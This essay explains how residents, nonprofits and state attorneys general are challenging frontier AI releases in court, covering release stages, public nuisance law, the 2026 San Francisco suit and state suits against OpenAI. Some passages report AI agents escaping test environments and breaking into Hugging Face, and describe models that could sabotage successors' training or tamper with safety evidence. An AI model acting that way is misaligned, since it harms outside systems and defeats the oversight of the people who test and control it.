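# Public challenges to the release of frontier AI models over catastrophic and uncertain risks

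## What the release of a frontier model is and who decides it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are among the best known. A developer trains the model on a very large amount of text and other data, which produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and use it for almost any task, from drafting a letter to looking for security holes in a bank's software.

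*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for government oversight, defined frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities, and a model's developer may fail to notice them.

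Residents, researchers, nonprofits and state attorneys general now want to know whether they can contest the release of a frontier model on the ground that it might cause a catastrophe. In autumn 2026, some plaintiffs asked courts to halt frontier development altogether. Whether a challenge is possible depends largely on which decision is contested, because a release involves several decisions, companies make most of them, and the law treats a company's decision quite differently from a government's.

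### From the company's servers to the public

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer, whether to a few partners, to paying users or to anyone who wants to download it.

Before any of that comes internal use, when only the company's own staff and systems run the model, and this stage already carries risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, describes AI systems that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies. A model used heavily there might influence the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*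 (2026) that the incident had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A challenge aimed only at the release comes too late to address the risks of internal use.

The next step is often a limited preview. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners and postponed the public launch at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. General access followed in July, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*. General access usually means hosted access, in which people use the model through an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls.

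A model can be at two stages of release at once, so whether it has been released may have no single answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, TechCentral reported, but Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and lifted some safeguards for Mythos, which in July only certain "trusted" American organizations could use. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) offers more exact terms. An "access style" is a way of using a model, such as chatting with it, retraining it on new data or inspecting its weights, and an "access regime" is the whole set of styles that a developer grants to its various groups of users. An objection to a release is clearer if it specifies the access style and the group of users.

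In the last stage, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Many developers never do this with their strongest models, but others do, and they have reasons to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against open weights at the frontier but acknowledges that they allow private local use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing, and reduce dependence on a handful of providers.

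A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts. In June 2026, Anthropic abruptly switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US export control order. The government lifted the curbs less than three weeks later, according to Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*. Switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it, such as writing malicious code. It also does not stop someone who has copied the weights from the company's servers from running the model, which is why Anthropic's recommendations cover stolen weights as well as misuse through its products.

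Nobody can recall downloaded weights. A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. According to the *MAIAM* paper, the developer loses all of these controls over any copy that leaves its servers. The new holder can remove the safety training, connect the model to other tools and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) presents staged release as an option, in which access opens gradually so that developers and defenders can monitor uptake at each step.

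Downloadable models are not always far behind closed ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

A court order to suspend a hosted model can still help a month after launch. If the developer is releasing open weights, the order has to come before the upload, because afterwards a judge can make the developer take down its own files but can do very little about copies other people have made.

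### Who decides at each step

The developer mostly decides whether to release a frontier model. The large companies have each published a safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests of a new model and recommends what safeguards it needs. The recommendation goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions", in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No outsider has a right to object under this procedure. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release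 it.

The companies also write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy then in force with a substantially different one. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. Even if this reasoning is sound, a challenger who relies on one of the company's promises may find it replaced within months.

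Decisions about who gets access have been even looser. In 2024, Kembery and Reed judged them to be often ad hoc, opaque and based on little evidence. They pointed out that OpenAI's framework at the time provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Companies have since revised their frameworks, but OpenAI did not name its GPT-5.6 preview partners in 2026.

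Governments can act before or after a release, but their formal role beforehand is small because most releases need no licence. In the United States, a developer may generally release a model without asking permission. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up only a voluntary pre-release review and disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence. Critics such as the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, consider the review voluntary in name only. According to AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the review covers only closed models. If that is right, the government does not review open-weight models, the only kind whose release cannot be reversed.

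China is the main exception. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-release vetting, writes that the Chinese government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. Australia may move partly in the same direction. Its government announced in November 2026 that frontier companies would have to admit independent evaluators and answer to a new safety regulator. But the law firm Piper Alderman, in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), its summary of the parliamentary report that followed, cautions that the committee's recommendations do not change current law.

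After a release, a regulator can act only if some law gives it the power. The export control order against Anthropic shows that a government may find that power in law written mainly for another purpose. Powers written specifically for dangerous models are still mostly proposals. In November 2026 advisers to California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown where there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such authority today, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that its legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) surveyed frontier AI bills in Washington in late November,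 and none had yet become law.

### What an outsider can contest

Suppose a company wants to store fireworks in a warehouse at the end of a residential street. A woman who lives opposite wants to stop it, and she has three possible targets.

She can challenge the company's own decision to store fireworks there. The AI counterpart is the decision by OpenAI's or Anthropic's leadership to release a model. She needs a rule of law that the company is breaking or is about to break, because showing that the decision was generally reckless is not enough. One candidate is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as health or safety. Her claim would be that the fireworks could blow up the street and so endanger everyone who walks down it.

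If the town requires a permit for the warehouse and has granted one, she can challenge the permit instead. For an AI release, the counterpart is an approval, a government decision, formal or informal, on which the release depends. She would challenge the permit through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge asks whether the town had the power to grant the permit, followed the required procedure and considered what the law required, not whether the warehouse is a good idea. Without a permit, the judge has nothing to review, which is why the absence of licences matters so much to anyone who would challenge an AI release.

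If the town's fire inspector has the power to close the warehouse but does nothing, a challenger can contest that failure to act. She will usually have to show that the law requires the inspector to step in, rather than merely allowing him to. With AI, her challenge would often fail earlier because officials lack the power to act. California's officials, for example, have no shutdown power, so they cannot be at fault for not using it.

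Whichever target she picks, she will first have to show standing, which means having a sufficient stake of her own for a court to hear the claim. Someone whose bedroom faces the warehouse has an obvious stake, unlike someone who dislikes fireworks but lives three hundred miles away. She wants an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Because the fireworks may arrive long before a trial, she will probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which would keep them out until the court has decided the case.

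### Catastrophic and uncertain risks

The harms that people fear from frontier models are larger and less familiar than warehouse fires, which are common enough for insurers to keep figures on them. It helps to consider the size of these harms and their unfamiliarity separately.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Companies set different thresholds. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" for risks such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Where a statute such as California's SB 53 sets its own thresholds, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents. An attack that killed three thousand people would meet OpenAI's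 definition but might well not meet Anthropic's.

An uncertain risk is one whose probability nobody can estimate reliably from past cases. By contrast, if 300 of 10,000 patients in a drug trial develop a rash, a doctor can tell the next patient that the chance is about 3 in 100, and a statistician can estimate the margin of error. No such count exists for a model that helps someone start a pandemic, and a record of zero events offers only limited reassurance. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/*n*. Fifty uneventful releases would therefore still be compatible with a chance of nearly 6% per release. Even this inference assumes that the next model resembles the previous fifty, but developers mostly release a new frontier model because it can do things that the old ones could not.

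A risk can be catastrophic without being very uncertain. The failure of a large dam may kill thousands, but dams have failed before and engineers have studied why. Catastrophic risks from frontier models tend to be uncertain too, partly because of how companies choose which dangers to watch. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if, among other conditions, the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Such a harm has, almost by definition, next to no track record. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred.

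Testing a model reduces uncertainty about its risks but does not establish how often it would cause a disaster. In August 2026 OpenAI evaluated Astra, then an unreleased model, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. This finding gives a judge no estimate of how likely a disaster is.

Under these conditions, the outcome depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof, the duty to convince the decision-maker. Suppose the warehouse company wants to store a new compound that nobody has ever kept in bulk. In an ordinary lawsuit, the neighbour has to show that the compound is dangerous, and she will probably lose because there are no records. If a permit law requires the company to show safety first, the lack of records counts against the company instead. Anthropic recommends something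 close to the permit rule for its own industry. It says a frontier developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, ideally to third parties with the authority to decide whether the argument is good enough. At present, no third party has that authority over most releases, so the company that makes the argument also decides whether to accept it.

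## The case for asking courts to stop releases under existing law

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop five AI developers from building anything more capable than what they already had. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX's AI arm). Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

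The nonprofits are suing the developers, so their case depends on which law they can accuse the developers of breaking.

### Why the nonprofits want a court to act now

The plaintiffs' argument starts from the developers' own statements. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". If they can prove this from the companies' own words, they avoid a long dispute over whether the danger is real and have evidence of knowledge, which can matter a good deal in nuisance law. But most of the warnings are about AI in general, and a chief executive who thinks AI may end in disaster has not admitted that his company's next model will cause one.

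The nonprofits also argue that nobody else is protecting the public. Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The White House accord that leading developers signed in September asks for outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not require them to get anyone's permission. The plaintiffs are therefore asking a court to act, and Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, wants it to "apply existing law", according to the plaintiffs' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop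 Development of Advanced AI*.

Judges traditionally grant an injunction only where money would be an inadequate remedy, and the nonprofit plaintiffs have a very strong argument that it would be inadequate here. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a frontier developer whose system causes physical injury or property damage may have to pay compensation if it was negligent in developing, storing or releasing it. Suing after the harm works tolerably well for ordinary accidents but badly for a catastrophe, because compensation requires a defendant who can pay and a claimant who is still alive. The plaintiffs cite a filing that Anthropic made with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there that the whole insurance industry combined might be unable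 to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits' argument is weaker when they describe what the law forbids. Platkin says it is "patently illegal" for companies to release products they know are unsafe "in any respect", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. But manufacturers lawfully sell thousands of products, such as ladders, that they know will injure some of their customers. Legality mostly depends on whether the danger is reasonable given what the product is for. The nonprofits only need a court to accept that knowingly exposing the public to a chance of mass death is unreasonable, which many people would accept, and that some existing law already prohibits it.

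### How California's Unfair Competition Law borrows other laws

The nonprofits bring a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *Just the Docs* (Nagle, 2026), a summary of the case for the legal site Just Security. Despite its name, the law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" (section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code), and the person who sues need not be a competitor. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the 63-page complaint, emphasizes the words "unlawful" and "unfair".

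The word "unlawful" in California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over violations of almost any other law. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that the statute "borrows" those violations and makes them grounds for a separate suit. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the court let a private group sue a supermarket chain under the statute for allegedly selling cigarettes to children, even though the criminal law against such sales gave private groups no right to sue. California's voters narrowed this route in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property of its own. The nonprofits therefore say that they have had to divert resources from other work.

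"Unfair" also covers conduct that no statute specifically forbids. California's courts have never settled on one test for unfairness outside disputes between competitors. Some judges weigh the harm of the practice against its usefulness. Others require the practice to go against a public policy set out in a constitution, statute or regulation, so that they are not just enforcing their own sense of fairness.

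The nonprofits seem to have written their claims to meet the stricter test. According to Athrappully, they accuse the developers of violating California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI development, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access. Some of these grounds are much stronger than others.

The policy of safe frontier development presumably comes from SB 53, which offers only limited support for a court-ordered freeze. California's legislators said they wanted frontier AI to be safe, but they chose to pursue that goal through publication and reporting. A judge who ordered a freeze based on that policy would be going well beyond what the legislators were willing to do.

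The computer-access claim has the strongest factual support. The nonprofits allege that AI agents escaped testing environments and got into outside systems, and OpenAI has acknowledged the July break-in at Hugging Face. But California's main computer-crime statute punishes people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and OpenAI did not instruct its agents to attack anyone. The plaintiffs respond by citing a California law which, as Athrappully describes it, prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Losing that defence would not establish that anyone at the company knew about the break-in at the time. Even if the plaintiffs proved a series of break-ins, the most natural result would be an order about how companies contain their agents. The plaintiffs want much more than that, and for it they rely mainly on public nuisance.

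The Unfair Competition Law suits plaintiffs who want a halt rather than compensation. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under it, only an injunction or the return of money that the defendant wrongly took. A judge decides the case without a jury. Section 17203 is the most useful provision for the nonprofits because it allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, as well as anyone who already has. A court could therefore block the next model before its release if it thought the model would be unlawful.

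### What counts as a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything "injurious to health". A nuisance is public when it affects an entire community, a neighbourhood or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang that had taken over part of San José, the state's Supreme Court added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. An interference is substantial if an ordinary member of the community would find it seriously harmful. To decide whether it is unreasonable, a court weighs the gravity of the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it.

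An AI catastrophe would affect a considerable number of people, but it is harder to show that the harm is "substantial", because the largest harms on the plaintiffs' list have not occurred. The nonprofits therefore rely on past incidents as well as potential future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. On this theory, the nuisance already exists because agents break into other people's computers, and more capable models will make it worse. This is a stronger argument than one based only on a predicted disaster, though the judge may notice that the past incidents, while serious, killed nobody.

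A court would next weigh the risks against the social value. The nonprofits are asking for an order that would leave existing models available, so a judge would have to count only the extra benefit of models that nobody outside the companies has used yet. An order that switched off existing products would fail this test almost at once, because very many people use them for work, study and medical questions. The developers can reply that the extra benefit may be enormous, but they would then be speculating about the future, which they will presumably accuse the plaintiffs of doing.

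The nonprofits can cite a helpful California precedent on the connection between product and harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove the danger of lead paint from older houses. The companies no longer controlled the paint, which had been on other people's walls for decades. The court held them responsible because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing that it was hazardous. Platkin uses similar reasoning when he says that the developers create a nuisance by "knowingly developing and deploying" dangerous systems. The lead paint case differs from his in important ways, because cities and counties brought it, not private groups, and the lead was already poisoning children.

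### Stopping a nuisance before it happens

Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it happens, under a doctrine called anticipatory nuisance. They usually require the harm to be very likely, not merely possible.

One of the best-known successes is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company had state permits to bury toxic chemical waste above an abandoned coal mine in Wilsonville, Illinois, a village of a few hundred people. The villagers feared that the ground would sink, the containers would break and the chemicals would leak into the soil and water or even explode. None of this had happened when they went to court, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the waste would escape, and the court concluded that serious harm was "highly probable" and that judges need not wait for it to happen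 before acting.

Neighbours who could offer only fears of future harm have been less successful. In *Nicholson v. Connecticut Half-Way House* (1966), residents of a street in Hartford won an injunction to stop a charity from opening a home for newly released prisoners. They expected crime and falling house prices. The Connecticut Supreme Court overturned the injunction because nothing had yet gone wrong and the residents could only speculate that it would.

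A California case is closer to AI and less favorable to the nonprofits. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), the owners of buildings beside an airport sued over its jet fuel tanks because they feared a catastrophic accident. A state appeals court rejected their nuisance claims because fear of a future disaster was not a present interference with their property and did not set them apart from everyone else near the tanks. The claims failed even though the way fuel tanks can kill people was known from a long record of fires.

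Under the Wilsonville standard, the plaintiffs in the San Francisco suit would lose even on their best evidence. Their complaint cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI's future going very badly. Even if a judge took that figure at face value, as the probability of catastrophe from these companies' work, it would fall short of "highly probable". The standard would therefore not stop a risk that hardly anybody would accept from a dump next door that might explode.

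In a separate opinion in *Wilsonville* in 1981, Justice Howard Ryan of the Illinois court agreed with the result but thought that requiring harm to be "highly probable" was too rigid. He proposed that the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. Under his rule, a 25% chance of catastrophe would be far more than enough, and a 1% chance probably would be too. The nonprofits need a rule like this. But Ryan was writing only for himself, and a California judge doesn't have to follow even the majority of an Illinois court.

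### The order the nonprofits want

According to EconoTimes, the requested injunction would bar the defendants from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the date of the complaint. It would also bar them from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research aimed at building more capable ones.

This suit challenges more than a release, because the ban on development also covers internal use. The ban on autonomous research has a similar purpose. The nonprofits fear "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their successors with less and less human involvement. This could happen without the public ever getting access to any of the systems.

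The order would apparently limit each company to the capability of its own best model on 12 November. A developer that was behind on that date could not release a model as capable as those its rivals were already selling. It is also unclear whether "most capable" includes models that a company had finished but not released. If it does, the order could still allow a developer to launch a new and more dangerous product, provided the model existed by that date.

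Somebody would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model may write better software than the old one but give worse answers about chemistry. An update that helps a model recognize malicious requests makes it more capable in one sense, but the plaintiffs surely don't want to forbid such updates. A judge could appoint an expert to settle these disputes, as courts do in complicated patent and environmental cases. But the expert would need access to the companies' unreleased models, and the companies would contest each finding.

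Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, recognizes much of this. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*, he thinks any suspension must specify which work has to stop, how someone will verify compliance and what happens to violators. He believes this requires government inspections and an authority with power to halt prohibited work. His organization also wants federal safety standards, and it wants the United States to negotiate with China so that the country does not lose its position against China during a pause. A judge in San Francisco can provide very little of that. The lawsuit makes most sense as a way to halt development until a legislature acts, and the fund has asked the new Congress to begin with a freeze.

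Accounts differ on when the freeze would end. UA.News describes a suspension that lasts until the companies prove that the technology is under human control, whereas EconoTimes and Nagle mention no condition for lifting it. Few judges would order a freeze with no end, since it would permanently ban progress in one industry. If proof of control ended the freeze, it would work more like a licensing requirement.

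When these accounts appeared in mid-November, no judge had ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations or evidence, or on whether the law allows such an order. Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of serious control problems substantial, but he finds the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult". He also objects that the plaintiffs equate not fully understanding a model with being unable to control it. Doctors prescribe some medicines with acceptable risks even though nobody fully understands how they work.

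### Florida and eight other states

State governments sued before the nonprofits did. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the Circuit Court for Highlands County, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists the complaint's ten counts as four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The state's demands include penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

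The June complaint is about ChatGPT and its users and has little to do with human extinction. Florida alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance. In the complaint itself, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to stop OpenAI from continuing its practices "in the State of Florida". These too are allegations, but they concern events that Florida believes have already happened, so the nuisance count does not depend on predicting a catastrophe. An attorney general also sues on behalf of the whole public and does not have to show that the nuisance has hurt his office in particular, while a private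 group might have to show such harm to itself.

The case moved to federal court and has since returned to state court. A defendant can generally move a case to federal court only if the claim raises a question of federal law or the parties are citizens of different states, and a state does not count as a citizen under this rule. OpenAI also had little basis for arguing that the claim raised a federal question. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state relies exclusively on Florida law and expressly disclaims any federal claim, even where it mentions federal statutes. The choice of court matters because the federal rules on who may sue over a future harm do not bind state judges.

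In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Florida went further and asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reported in November that the motion was still pending. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. He said OpenAI was willing to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

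The pause may make an emergency order look less urgent. But OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and the purpose of Florida's motion is to take that decision away from the company. A bigger problem for the state is that its motion goes further than its complaint. If ChatGPT harmed teenagers in Florida, a court could order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats teenagers there. The state needs another argument to justify control over every model that OpenAI trains in other states for customers worldwide.

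Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, in courts across the country, according to Hindustan Times. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties too, along with an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

Unlike the San Francisco cap, at least as EconoTimes describes it, both of these proposed orders would allow development if OpenAI met a condition. In effect, the judge would create a licensing system for one company and put the burden of proof on it. Florida's version is easier to run, since courts have long used outside monitors to supervise prisons and police departments. The eight states' condition is harder to apply because people disagree about human values and researchers have no accepted test for whether a model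 is aligned with them, so OpenAI could not be sure what it had to show. Depending on how strict the judge was, the condition might amount to a ban or might be met with a few reassuring test results.

### Tam Hunt's attempt to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Private plaintiffs had already tried something similar with fewer resources. The Daily Dot's *OpenAI sued for facilitating the eventual creation of autonomous, evil, murder bots* describes a proposed class action in California by a Florida woman. Most of her concrete complaints were about personal data, but her lawyers also wanted OpenAI to halt further commercial deployment until it had added safety measures to prevent the technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others".

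In 2025 Tam Hunt, a Hawaii resident, brought a narrower case in federal court, which he explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. For two years he had worked with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to write the precautionary principle into Hawaii's law, so that the state could act before harm occurred. The bills failed early. Hunt found no safeguards on AI at any level of government, and he turned to the courts for the same reason the nonprofits gave a year later.

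Hunt asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that normally lasts days or weeks until a judge can hold a proper hearing. It would have barred OpenAI from deploying ChatGPT and its other products in Hawaii until the company could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. Hunt went further than the nonprofits by seeking to remove a product that people in Hawaii were already using, but he asked for much less in another respect, because OpenAI could have gone on developing whatever it liked. He cited the 2023 statement, signed by Altman among others, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. An order limited to one state would have done little about that risk, the one that worried him most, because a rogue AI system outside Hawaii could still harm people there.

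Hunt does not appear to have obtained his order, and ChatGPT has remained available in Hawaii. In its first response, OpenAI argued that the court should dismiss the case because regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt replied in his essay that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to this president or this Congress, especially when they had done nothing to regulate AI.

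## The case against letting outsiders block releases in court

OpenAI's first defence in the Hawaii lawsuit was that a judge should not decide the matter. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's objection that the court could not rule "without subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". The objection combines a constitutional argument with an argument about what judges are good at, and the second is much more persuasive.

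### Political questions

The political question doctrine keeps federal courts out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question. The two that matter most are that the Constitution gives the issue to another branch of government and that there is no legal standard by which a judge could decide it. In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), Walter Nixon, a judge whom the Senate had removed from office, asked the courts to review how the Senate had tried him. The Supreme Court refused because the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole" power to try impeachments.

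Tam Hunt's claims against OpenAI look nothing like a political question. The Constitution does not put Congress or the president in sole charge of dangerous products, and judges have decided nuisance claims for centuries. A claim does not become a political question merely because its subject is important or politicians argue about it. The doctrine also divides power among the branches of the federal government, so it is doubtful that it binds a state judge applying state law, as the San Francisco judge will.

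OpenAI could cite some precedents. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed claims, including nuisance and negligence, against the maker of bulldozers that the Israeli army had used to demolish homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so ruling against Caterpillar would have meant condemning American foreign policy. In 2009 a federal judge in California dismissed a nuisance suit by Kivalina, an Alaskan village that blamed oil and power companies for the erosion of its coast. She saw no standard for deciding how much greenhouse gas was too much, and OpenAI could argue that there is none for catastrophic risk either. But the appeals court upheld the Kivalina dismissal on a different ground, and most nuisance cases require a judge to decide how much of something is too much.

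Hunt argued in reply to OpenAI that states could act because the Senate had just removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). He also claimed that Hawaii's courts had already built "the exact legal framework" for his case, MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports. He meant largely the state's public trust doctrine, which protects natural resources. The judge rejected that claim outright because the doctrine binds the state government, not private companies such as OpenAI.

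In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the whole suit because Hunt lacked standing. In a footnote, she declined to "wade into" whether AI regulation is a political question.

### What judges are good at

A more modest argument with better prospects is that even if judges are allowed to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, they could leave the decision to people with technical staff and a mandate from voters. The Oklahoma Supreme Court took this view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It said nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products, and that judges should leave such policy problems to the other branches. OpenAI made much the same argument in Hawaii when it described ChatGPT as "a lawful product".

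California has its own version of this argument, and the developers in the San Francisco case will very likely use it. The state's courts can decline to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if the requested order would make the judge do an agency's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a state appeals court declined to enforce minimum nursing hours in care homes because checking the hours at each home was work for the state health department.

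The plaintiffs can reply that no agency checks frontier AI development the way a health department checks nursing hours, so a judge who leaves it to the experts is leaving it to the defendants. Other courts have been more willing than Oklahoma's to apply nuisance law to products. In the summer of 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to abate a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. That case concerned harm already done, though, so the judge did not have to predict what an unbuilt product would do.

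Judges are not obviously worse than legislators at judging these risks. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, warned in Hindustan Times that "we're legislating from the hip" because we don't quite understand what technology is doing to society. A judge has to hear evidence from both sides and give reasons. But she hears only the witnesses the parties call, and if she gets it wrong, voters in the rest of the country cannot replace her.

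### Writing an order that works

A model's abilities depend partly on the system around it, which is a problem for a cap on capability like the one the nonprofits want. A developer can leave the weights untouched and give the model better tools, more time to work on each problem, or a thousand copies of itself to work with. The result may be far more capable than the earlier model, without any further training. A routine software update could violate an order that covers such changes, but an order that leaves them out would let developers keep increasing capability by other means.

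Vagueness matters more in an injunction than in a corporate promise because a judge can fine or jail people who disobey the injunction. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), the US Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding against a union because the order did not make clear what the union had to do.

One way around this is to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, and a judge could forbid any training run larger than the company's largest so far. Such an order would be clear and fairly easy to check, but the company could still build better models under it, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

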